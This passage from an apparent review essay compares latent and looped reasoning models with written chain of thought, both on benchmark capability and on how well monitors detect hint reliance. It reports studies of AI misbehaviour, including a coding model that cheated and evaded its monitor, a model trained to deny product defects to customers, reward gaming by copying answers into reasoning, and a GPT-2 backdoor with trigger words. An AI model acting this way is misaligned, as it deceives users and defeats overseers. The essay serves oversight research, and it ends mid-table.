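Weak interventions inflate monitors' scores. If the hint had raised the share of C answers only from 20% to 25%, R would be 0.2, and a monitor that flagged half the runs at random would get a perfect recall score and a g-mean² of 0.5. A latent model could therefore seem easier to monitor than its counterpart that reasons in text just because hints affected its answers less.

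Chance is a further problem. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues explain that when a hint has no effect, about half of the questions will still show a positive total effect. Their original method kept all of these questions. They now use 60% of the 30 runs in each condition to select questions whose effect is clearly above zero, and the rest to calculate the score. Under the old method, one model had seemed to become less monitorable late in training, when it was supposedly giving wrong answers on purpose. Under the new method, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified, too few to report a score, and the apparent decline turned out to be noise.

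The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts this two-stage method for a model from outside OpenAI. In their study of looped models, Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times per condition and kept those with a positive total effect, so one extra hinted answer in four runs was enough for a question to be kept. However, they compared different numbers of loops on the same questions, so changes in which questions were selected can't be mistaken for changes in monitorability.

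### Training a model to be informative

If monitorability depends on what the text reveals about the output, developers could reward that directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, Anwar and colleagues have a model answer each prompt x several times, producing chains of thought z_1 to z_n and outputs o_1 to o_n. The reward for the i-th attempt is

r_i = (1 / length of o_i) × [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log(average over k of p(o_i | x, z_k))]

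The first term is high if the output is likely after its own CoT, and the second is high if the output is likely on average across all the CoTs. Suppose there are two attempts, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. If both CoTs made the output equally likely, the reward would be zero.

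Anwar and colleagues make the reward harder to exploit in two ways. They cap it for the most informative quarter of CoTs, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given CoT, because it could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code. The method uses no labels or monitor feedback, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade.

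They tested the new training method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. The first was the open-weight OpenAI model they had trained to reason briefly. The method recovered 56% of the coverage and legibility score that the model had lost on science questions, and kept 80% of the reduction in reasoning length. Simply rewarding longer CoTs was competitive here, so this result provides little evidence about the method itself.

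The second was the coding model that had learned to evade its monitor. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the model's cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding length produced equally long CoTs, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

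Much of the benefit came from the coding model cheating less. It cheated in 86% of its attempts before the training and 27% after, mostly because it now wrote reasoning that led to honest code. The monitor still missed more than half of the remaining cheating.

The third model was trained first on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers, then on others describing a monitor that would look for signs of this in its reasoning. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 56% of conversations, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the new training, the model denied the defect in 25% of such conversations, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

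A model could also earn the reward by copying its answer into its CoT. When Anwar and colleagues told a model in their earlier paper that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of CoTs containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. In the later experiments, deleting such copies hardly affected the monitors' performance.

The training also made hidden states easier to read. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, a linear probe predicted from the hidden state partway through the CoT whether the final answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 71% to 80%. It also improved on two similar benchmarks.

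This method could apply to the text that looped models still write, but not directly to Coconut's thoughts. Coconut produces the same thoughts every time it gets the same prompt, so each output is as likely after its own thoughts as after the average, and the reward is always zero. Adding noise to the thoughts would make the reward positive, but the model calculates the probabilities, and it can use its own vectors whether or not anyone else can read them. To make latent reasoning easier to oversee, the reward would have to depend on what a separate, limited monitor can predict, which would again give the model a particular monitor to evade.

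## How much capability does latent reasoning add?

Whether latent reasoning adds capability, and how much, depends on the baseline. A model that answers immediately is the easiest to beat. The same model trained to write out its steps is harder, and is also the baseline for oversight cost. Other comparisons hold parameters, training data, computing power or time equal. Latent models often do better in some of these comparisons and worse in others.

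### Coconut

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require more planning. The step counts below include continuous thoughts and written tokens but not pause tokens. iCoT is an earlier method that trains a model to answer immediately by removing its written steps token by token.

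| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K steps | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| iCoT | 30.0% | 2.2 | 98.2% | 8.2 |
| Staged training, no thoughts | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
| Staged training, pause tokens | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |

On GSM8K, Coconut scored 17.6 points higher than the model that answered immediately and 8.8 points lower than explicit CoT, using about a third as many steps as CoT. The latent thoughts helped, since the same staged training without them reached only 21.6%. Accuracy also rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of latent thoughts per written step from zero to one to two.

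On ProsQA, Coconut beat explicit CoT by 19.5 points, mainly because explicit CoT did poorly. The explicit CoT model often made up statements that weren't in the puzzle and scored barely higher than the model that answered immediately. iCoT, which uses no thoughts, beat Coconut by 1.2 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the staged training, which fits the later finding that GPT-2 solves these puzzles just as well without its thoughts.

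Results on ProntoQA, an easier set of logic puzzles, follow the same pattern. Coconut scored 99.8% in 9 steps, while explicit CoT scored 98.8% in about 92. But the model that went through staged training without continuous thoughts scored 99.9% in 3 steps.

### CODI and SIM-CoT in larger models

Later methods nearly closed the gap to explicit CoT on GPT-2, but the gap reappeared in larger models. Fan, Svete and Lee compare several methods in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. All the models were trained on the same 385,000 maths problems, with steps written as short equations. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K.

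| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| Explicit CoT | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| LOTUS | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |

One way to read these figures is to ask how much of the benefit of writing a latent method recovers:

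share recovered = (latent − immediate) / (explicit − immediate)

CODI with SIM-CoT achieves nearly 100% of the gain from written reasoning on GPT-2, 92% on the 1-billion-parameter model and 72% on the 3-billion-parameter model. The share falls because the gain from written reasoning over an immediate answer grows from 24 points on the smallest model to 33 on the largest, while the latent method adds about 24 points on both.

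### A looped model that nearly matches explicit CoT

With 3 billion parameters, Fan and colleagues' looped model, LOTUS, recovers 95% of the benefit of writing out the reasoning. Adding CODI's distillation loss raises its accuracy from 70.0% to 70.6%, within a percentage point of explicit chain of thought. Fan and colleagues know of no earlier latent method that came this close in a model of that size.

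On three other sets of maths problems, LOTUS scored 63.9% on average, compared with 62.1% for explicit CoT. Most of that lead came from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, where LOTUS scored 75.7% and explicit CoT scored 71.0%. On GSM-Hard, the most difficult of the three, LOTUS scored lower than explicit CoT, at 16.0% compared with 17.0%.

LOTUS needs both wide latent steps and enough loops. By default it sets aside 150 latent positions, 25 for each of six steps, and loops over them six times. With one position per step it scored 49.7%. A version trained with only two loops scored 14.6%, below the 38.3% the same base model scores when it answers immediately.

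The main advantage of LOTUS is speed. It finished its reasoning in 133 milliseconds on average, while explicit CoT took 339. When Fan and colleagues used training data with steps in full sentences instead of equations, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and explicit CoT took 964, with almost the same accuracy (68.1% and 68.4%). Other latent methods did much worse with full sentences. CODI, for instance, scored 55.9%.

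LOTUS saves time but not computation. It loops six times over 150 positions, making about 900 position updates, whereas a solution written in equations takes roughly 25 tokens. The updates are fast because the chip can process many positions at once. Going from 6 to 300 positions added only 30 milliseconds. Fan and colleagues timed the models on one question at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. A server busy with many users would have less spare capacity, so the speed advantage could shrink.

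### Written reasoning on hard problems

*Sep-Latent* (October 2026) compresses reasoning at the separators between written steps. It reported a score of 56.8% on grade-school maths, against 56.2% for explicit CoT. Its tests used models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The 0.6-point lead is hard to interpret because the explicit CoT baseline varies between studies. Fan and colleagues report 58.4% for explicit CoT in a model with a billion parameters, which is higher than both of *Sep-Latent*'s scores.

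Another option is to make only part of the reasoning latent. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (November 2026) describes VITAL, a method that keeps the most important 20% of the tokens in each step as text and compresses the rest. Its training data is also grade-school maths.

These results don't establish that latent reasoning can match written reasoning on hard problems in large models. GSM8K is no longer a difficult test, since small models that write long solutions now score above 90% on it. The written solutions used as the baseline are also very short, whereas current reasoning models may write thousands of tokens as they try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Six latent steps that can replace a few equations may not be able to replace that kind of search.

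### Huginn and the cost of looping

Most looped models still write out their reasoning, so they need a different baseline, an ordinary transformer that also writes out its reasoning.

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn with different numbers of loops. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 49.1% with four loops to 69.5% with 16 and 69.9% with 32. On GSM8K, where the model wrote out its reasoning, it scored 0% with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on the scoring rule.

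Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn without loops that had the same number of parameters. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 9.0% on GSM8K and the version without loops scored 1.8%. However, looping greatly increased the computation needed for training. They estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, about nine times Huginn's size.

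Their results include such a model, a version of OLMo 2 that had also seen 800 billion tokens, which allows a rough comparison at equal compute:

| Benchmark | Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, multiple choice) | 31.4% | 59.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 38.2% | 54.7% |
| GSM8K with written reasoning | 32.6% | 26.8% |
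| MATH (competition problems) | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 23.2% | 17.7% |

Huginn was better at maths and programming but much worse at questions that need knowledge, where it barely beat guessing on MMLU. Differences in training data may explain part of this, but parameter count is a more direct explanation. In experiments with artificial facts, Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, found that models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops. Looping did help models combine facts, for example by following a chain from one to the next. A looped model with a ninth of the parameters should therefore know less, even if it reasons better.

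### Ouro against larger models

Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scored 82.4% and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-4B scored 59.6%. The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro scored 90.9% and Qwen3-8B scored 62.3%. On MMLU, the two Ouro models scored 5.8 and 2.0 points lower, respectively, than these larger Qwen3 models.

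Zhu and colleagues then trained Ouro models further on worked solutions so that they reason at length in text. The larger of these scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench (76.4% against 75.3%). But it scored lower on the 2025 AIME, a difficult US maths contest for school students (50.3% against 66.7%), and on graduate-level science questions (52.7% against 59.1%). The claim that Ouro matches models up to three times its size therefore holds for some hard tasks but not others.

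Equal parameters also don't mean equal cost. With four loops, the 2.6-billion model does about as much work per token as an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters, so it costs more to run than Qwen3-8B. Training cost points the other way. Multiplying parameters by loops and training tokens gives a rough measure, in billions of parameters times trillions of tokens:

Ouro: 2.6 × 4 × 7.7 ≈ 80
Qwen3-8B: 8 × 36 = 288

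By this measure, Ouro needed less than a third as much training compute. But the training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

### Loopie and equal training time

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested looping more directly by training two mixture-of-experts models, one ordinary and one looped, on the same data for the same length of time. The ordinary model has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token, and the looped model, Loopie, has 20 billion, with 2 billion active.

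Gao and colleagues designed Loopie by halving the number of layers in the ordinary model and running each layer twice before moving to the next. Fewer layers take up less memory during training, so each chip could process twice as many examples at once. They used the time this saved to widen the model and add a few layers, until a training step took as long as in the ordinary model.

Loopie lagged at first, but it caught up after about 600 billion tokens and was still ahead on the average of eight benchmarks when the run ended at 800 billion. Gao and colleagues found the same advantage at four smaller sizes, where the ordinary baselines had from 0.15 billion to 1 billion parameters.

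The paper describes this comparison as compute-matched, but it matched time on the same hardware. Loopie performs about 1.42 times as many operations per token by a simple count. Time may matter more to a company that pays for chips by the hour, but the result is weaker evidence that looping makes better use of each operation.

The gain also required little extra hidden depth. A token passes through 54 layers in Loopie (27 layers, twice each), compared with 48 in the ordinary model and up to 192 in the larger Ouro model.

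After more training, including 2 trillion tokens of worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, Loopie scored 92.1% on AIME 2024 and 83.8% on AIME 2025. Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking, an ordinary model of similar design, scored 90.1% and 83.8%. Loopie got these results by writing long solutions, with up to 64,000 tokens allowed per answer in the last stage of training, so its loops improve written reasoning rather than replace it.

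### The full-bandwidth transformer

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues also keeps its written reasoning. They describe its benefit mainly as a reduction in the training text needed. A one-billion-parameter model does about as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens. The reduction in compute is smaller because training takes several passes over some of the text. The table gives results after fine-tuning to follow instructions. Pretraining compute is the number of tokens processed, counting every pass.

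| Model | Training text (tokens) | Pretraining compute | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 billion | 200 billion | 62.9% | 42.4% | 37.2% |
| Full-bandwidth | 200 billion | 256 billion | 67.9% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary | 400 billion | 400 billion | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| Full-bandwidth | 400 billion | 512 billion | 71.0% | 45.4% | 47.2% |
| Ordinary | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% |

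The full-bandwidth model trained on 200 billion tokens roughly matched the ordinary model trained on 400 billion, using 36% less pretraining compute. The results were less consistent at 400 billion tokens. The full-bandwidth model beat even the trillion-token model on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 it fell slightly behind the ordinary model trained on the same text.

Wang and colleagues also turned the feedback off without changing the model's weights. On GSM8K, this lowered the score of the 200-billion-token model from 67.9% to 64.5%, still above the ordinary model's 62.9%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from using the feedback while answering, and the rest from the extra training passes.

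A model that can hold intermediate results in its hidden states should need to write less. Wang and colleagues saw this mostly before fine-tuning, when they gave the model no worked examples. The differences in average length were small, with answers 3% shorter on GSM8K and 2% shorter on MATH-500, but 5% longer on HumanEval. They suspect that worked examples from ordinary models teach this one to spell out steps it could keep in its hidden states. Training it on its own answers might preserve the shorter style, which would leave a monitor less text to read, but they haven't tested this.

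### What limits the gains

Running a model for more loops than it was trained with often makes it worse. The larger reasoning version of Ouro was trained with four loops because training with eight was unstable. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 3.0% with one loop, 52.0% with two and 70.3% with three, then fell to 64.7% with four and 39.0% with eight. Huginn, which was trained with a random number of loops, levelled off instead.

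*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the continuous-thought models Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT can also lose accuracy by completing all their planned latent steps. Once a model has formed candidate answers, later steps mainly revise them, sometimes for the worse. Letting the models stop early improved accuracy on several arithmetic benchmarks and reduced computation.

Training with more loops also brings diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues chose two loops because further loops added less than spending the same compute on a larger model or more data. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites scaling research that found another loop helps substantially less than another block of new layers. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a recipe for training mixture-of-experts models with more loops and tests it on models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

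The training schedule that kept the full-bandwidth transformer's feedback stable at 200 billion tokens failed at 400 billion. Wang and colleagues fixed this by using more passes late in training. One of the schedules that worked raised total compute from 1.28 to 1.5 times that of an ordinary model.

Latent feedback can also rule out ways of running a model faster. Some models predict several tokens at once, but the full-bandwidth transformer needs the hidden state from each token before it can compute the next, so it can't currently use this method. Coconut also has to compute its continuous thoughts one after another.

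Looped models need more memory when each loop keeps its own cache. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's cache while writing its answer, which cut this memory to a quarter. Accuracy stayed at about 78.9% on GSM8K and fell from 82.4% to 80.4% on MATH-500. But when all loops share that cache, hidden computation can build up across the whole answer, which makes the model's opaque serial depth much greater.

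Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in written reasoning, is harder to apply to these designs. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro and found no significant improvement over training on worked solutions. They suggest that their small models had little left to gain, and that their software couldn't efficiently handle a varying number of loops. Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Loopie, which always uses two loops, until its validation scores stopped improving, so looping itself may not be the obstacle. Both models, though, were learning from text they had written.

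Exploration is a problem with continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same problem, but Coconut produces the same thoughts each time, so only its written answer can vary. The full-bandwidth transformer samples tokens, so its attempts do vary, but learning from them is slower. When training reuses attempts from an earlier version of the model, it has to recalculate how likely the current version is to produce each token. For the full-bandwidth transformer, an exact calculation requires going through the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues found that about three parallel passes give a good approximation here too, but they haven't yet used it in reinforcement learning.

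## Are continuous-thought models harder to monitor in a controlled test?

Ferreira and colleagues compared written and latent reasoning using the same base model, tasks and monitors. They trained four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answers immediately, one writes out its steps, and two reason through six continuous thoughts, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT.

The tasks were arithmetic problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice common-sense questions from ECQA. The written reasoning for GSM8K is a series of bare equations, like those for John's problem, and for ECQA it is a few short statements supporting the chosen option. The table gives each version's accuracy with and without a hint that states the correct answer.

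| Version | Arithmetic, no hint | Arithmetic, hint | Question answering, no hint | Question answering, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 25.5% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Explicit CoT | 61.9% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 86.4% |
| CODI | 55.5% | 30.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 29.5% | 64.4% | 66.4% |

Without a hint, reasoning helped on arithmetic but not on question answering, where the version that answered immediately did best.

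### Why the hint is correct

The hint is a remark at the end of the prompt. In John's problem, for example, the user would add that they think the answer is 60. Ferreira and colleagues ran each question with and without the hint. They counted an answer as hint-reliant if adding the hint changed it and the new answer matched the hint. The monitor sees only the run with the hint and has to work out whether the model would have answered differently without it.

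A wrong hint would make the test too easy for the monitor. Without a hint, the latent versions gave the same answer as a random wrong hint less than 1% of the time on arithmetic and less than 10% on question answering. Almost any answer that matched a wrong hint would therefore be hint-reliant, and the monitor could ignore the reasoning. With a correct hint, a model that answers 60 might have copied the user's hint or done the sum.

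The models also reacted very differently to the hint at first. On arithmetic, it lowered the accuracy of both latent versions by about 25 points, which left little reliance to detect. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions further on a mix of prompts with and without hints. Afterwards, every version answered correctly at least 93% of the time with the hint, while accuracy without it fell by at most 2.4 points. They saved copies of each model as its reliance on the hint grew, to compare versions at similar total effects.

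### What the monitors detected

Ferreira and colleagues tried several monitors:

- A fixed rule flags every answer that matches the hint.
- A prompted model, Qwen3-14B, looks for written reasoning that fails to support the hinted answer.
- A text classifier, which is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, reads the question, the hint and the model's output.
- A version of that classifier also reads the continuous thoughts as text, using either the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder.
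- A probe, also trained on labelled examples, reads the hidden states at the answer.

The next table gives the average AUROC over the saved copies, first for arithmetic and then for question answering. The figures may be off by about 0.01 because they are calculated from rounded results.

| Monitor | Immediate answer | Explicit CoT | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
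| Prompted model | not tested | 0.88 / 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Text classifier | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.92 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Classifier with logit lens | – | – | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.77 |
| Classifier with decoder | – | – | – | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| Probe | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.78 |

For an overseer with the text classifier, switching from explicit CoT to CODI on arithmetic has an oversight cost of

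0.92 − 0.81 = 0.11

Access to the logit lens reduces the oversight cost to 0.03, and with the probe it is 0.01. On question answering, the text classifier did better on CODI than on explicit CoT, so the cost is −0.10. Small differences mean little because the averages cover somewhat different ranges of hint-reliance. Still, the sign of the cost depends on the task, and Wang and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern when they varied the number of loops in looped models.

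### Working that contradicts the answer

Written reasoning helped the monitor on arithmetic because the model's answer often contradicted its working. In one example, the last written step is 16/20\*100=80, but the model then gives the hinted answer, 60. Ferreira and colleagues found such contradictions in 79% of hint-reliant arithmetic answers and 4% of the others. A monitor can catch most hint-reliant arithmetic answers by checking whether the answer follows from the working.

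On question answering, an answer counted as a mismatch when the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option. One model wrote that people usually use a comforter in a bedroom, then chose "living room". Mismatches occurred in only 26% of answers that relied on a hint, compared with 7% of the others. Finding a plausible reason for a given option is easier than finding equations that lead to a given number.

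To check this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in each hint-reliant answer to the commonsense questions with reasoning from another question chosen at random. This forced a mismatch, and the text classifier's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

These contradictions appear only when the model cannot or does not write reasoning that leads to the hinted answer. A stronger model might write such reasoning, which would then be less useful to a monitor.

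The test could also understate the value of written reasoning. The arithmetic models learned to write only equations, because including ordinary sentences lowered their accuracy. They therefore had no natural way to mention that the user had suggested 60. Larger reasoning models write much more freely, which may be one reason why OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading their CoTs worked much better than reading only their actions and outputs.

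Turning the continuous thoughts into text gave similarly uneven results. The logit lens often produced numbers from the calculation on arithmetic problems, which helped the classifier, but the text was uninformative on the commonsense questions. When asked where the US keeps its strategic gold reserve, SIM-CoT correctly chose Fort Knox, but its decoder turned all six thoughts into near-identical sentences about people taking a vacation in a house. SIM-CoT's stronger training signal for each thought therefore didn't make the model easier to monitor than CODI.

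### What the probe may be detecting

The probe scored 0.91 and 0.94 on the version that answers immediately, which has no intermediate reasoning steps to inspect. The probe's high scores on CODI and SIM-CoT therefore don't show that anyone can recover those models' reasoning.

Question difficulty is one possible explanation for how the text classifier reached 0.87 on arithmetic when the model gave only an answer. The hint is always correct, and after the extra training the models nearly always repeat it, so an answer that relies on the hint is usually one the model would have got wrong without it. A monitor could therefore do well just by learning which questions are too hard for the model. Comparing these results with those of a classifier that sees only the question would help test this, but Ferreira and colleagues don't report one.

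The probe relied mainly on the hidden states at the answer, but some of the signal remained when the monitors had access only to the reasoning. On arithmetic, reading the text mostly worked better for explicit CoT, while probing the hidden states worked better for the latent models. On question answering, the probe had a slight advantage, but scores were generally lower.

Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* shows that a probe's score can be misleading without controls. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes on the trained model reached an AUROC of 1.0 at every loop, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes that saw only the input embeddings. A single number recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes could therefore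 have been detecting the leak in the input rather than anything the model had learned to do with it.

That shortcut doesn't work in Ferreira and colleagues' test because every run given to the monitor contains a hint. The monitor has to distinguish runs in which the hint mattered from those in which it didn't.

Probes can improve the monitoring of written reasoning too. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave hints to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and kept only the cases where the CoT didn't mention the hint. They compared probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole CoT. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and one applied after the reasoning did better. This selection of cases favoured the probes, because a reader would find the cases where the CoT mentioned the hint easiest.

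A developer whose model writes out its reasoning can monitor it using both the text and a probe. Ferreira and colleagues tested the two separately. With a probe, they found that latent reasoning caused almost no loss of oversight on arithmetic, but that result doesn't include anything a combined monitor might gain from the text.

### New questions and missing labels

Ferreira and colleagues also applied their monitors, without retraining them, to two new datasets. On SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, the probes lost at most 0.05 and the classifiers that read verbalised thoughts lost up to 0.10. On SIQA, which asks about social situations, the latent versions fared much worse:

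| Version | Probe on ECQA | Probe on SIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Explicit CoT | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On familiar questions, the probe detected reliance on hints better in CODI than in the model with written reasoning (explicit CoT). That advantage disappeared on SIQA, and for SIM-CoT the probe did little better than guessing. The text classifier scored 0.64 on both explicit CoT and CODI, and 0.62 on SIM-CoT.

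This loss matters because a developer would normally have to train monitors on artificial cases and hope they work on real ones. The classifiers and probes were trained on 1,500 arithmetic problems or 1,090 commonsense questions, each labeled by running the model with and without the hint. A developer can create such labels for planted hints, but not for an influence that nobody has thought of. Probes may also fail if later training rewards the model for evading them.

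The prompted model doesn't need labels, and it scored 0.88 on arithmetic with explicit CoT. For the latent versions, the only monitor in the study that works without labels is the fixed rule, which scored 0.62 on CODI. An overseer without labelled examples might therefore face a cost of about

0.88 − 0.62 = 0.26

This is probably too high, because Ferreira and colleagues didn't try the prompted model on the latent versions, where it could, for instance, judge whether a question looked too hard for a small model. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the ability to monitor latent models comes from having labelled examples. Written reasoning is useful partly because a monitor can start reading it without labelled examples.

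The study is also limited to one base model with a billion parameters and one behaviour, which Ferreira and colleagues trained into it. Their arithmetic test problems need only about three steps on average, so the results provide little evidence about long plans. They also point out that in earlier studies, removing latent thoughts did not lower accuracy on question answering, so the models in the question-answering comparison may barely use their latent reasoning.

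### Planted misbehaviour in a continuous-thought model

*Ulterior Motives* tests for something closer to a hidden bad intention. Sharan Ramjee trained GPT-2 with Coconut's staged method on 10,000 social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, and tested it on another 1,000. Ramjee also planted a backdoor with two trigger words. The arming trigger accompanies immoral reasoning, and the release trigger lets the model give an immoral answer, but only when the arming trigger is also present.

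| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training data | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

With only the arming trigger, the model's answers look almost normal, so Ramjee tested whether a probe could still detect a difference in the continuous thoughts. Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested them on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with no trigger, where nearly all the answers were moral.

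A probe on the first continuous thought transferred well, with an AUROC of 0.951. The score fell at every step, to 0.651 at the sixth thought. Ramjee suggests that the model forms an immoral plan early and then suppresses it as it prepares a moral answer, so monitors should concentrate on early thoughts.

A simpler explanation is that the probe might just detect traces of the arming trigger word, which appears in only one set of prompts in each comparison. Those traces could be strongest in the first thought and fade later. Testing an extra trigger word that has no effect on the model's behaviour would help to separate the two explanations. If the probe flagged that word as well, it would be detecting unusual input rather than immoral reasoning.

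The experiment also has no comparison model that writes out its reasoning, so it can't measure the oversight cost. It does show that a probe can distinguish two conditions that look the same judging by the answers alone, without anyone translating the continuous thoughts into text.

### Whether the thoughts affect the answer

Even a reliable probe on continuous thoughts would have limited use if the thoughts had little influence on what the model does. In Ramjee's model, the answer can depend directly on the two trigger words, because the model still attends to the prompt after generating the thoughts. Removing or swapping the thoughts would show how much they affect the answer.

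In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason in writing and with Coconut. They then replaced each model's reasoning on a question from the MMLU knowledge test with reasoning from a different question. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap, and how often the answer changed.

| Model | Explicit CoT accuracy | Answers changed | Coconut accuracy | Answers changed |
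|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

The wrong written reasoning misled every model, while the wrong continuous thoughts had little effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are mostly placeholders. The difference between the two results may be exaggerated, because the models had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, not on knowledge questions, and because the swapped text may name a specific wrong option that the model can copy.

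They got a similar result when they altered the reasoning directly. On harmful requests, they shifted the hidden states away from a direction associated with malicious instructions to see whether the model would start to comply. Shifting the states of the written reasoning succeeded 50% of the time in Llama 3 and 58% in Llama 2, while shifting the continuous thoughts succeeded 5% and 0% of the time. The gap was smaller in Qwen, at 12% for written reasoning and 10% for continuous thoughts.

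Zhang and colleagues also found that a Coconut model can depend heavily on a shortcut. They trained Llama 3 on questions preceded by a passage that favoured the correct answer without stating it. In testing, accuracy approached 100% when the passage favoured the correct answer, but was 13% with no passage and nearly zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer.

Errors that followed the misleading passage rose from 20% after the first round of training to nearly 100% from the second round on. The model wrote out all its reasoning in the first round and began using continuous thoughts in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to latent reasoning. They don't report results for a model that kept writing out its reasoning for the same number of rounds, so further training on the same shortcut could also explain the rise.

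## Can latent thoughts be translated back into words?

If a monitor could reliably turn continuous thoughts into text, most of the loss of oversight would disappear. Ferreira and colleagues found that such text helped a monitor on arithmetic but not on commonsense questions. To be useful more generally, a translation has to capture the reasoning the model relies on, and its errors have to be detectable.

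### A sum through the logit lens

The simplest verbaliser is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state and lists the likeliest tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers often apply it to earlier layers to see which tokens rank highest partway through the model's computation. A continuous thought comes from the last layer, so the lens gives the tokens the model would probably have written at that point if it had been producing text.

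*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 trained with Coconut. The problem is to find how long Carmen needs for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus if each crossword takes her 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

| State | Relevant numbers among the three likeliest tokens | Place in the solution |
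|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 3, 10 | Inputs to the first step |
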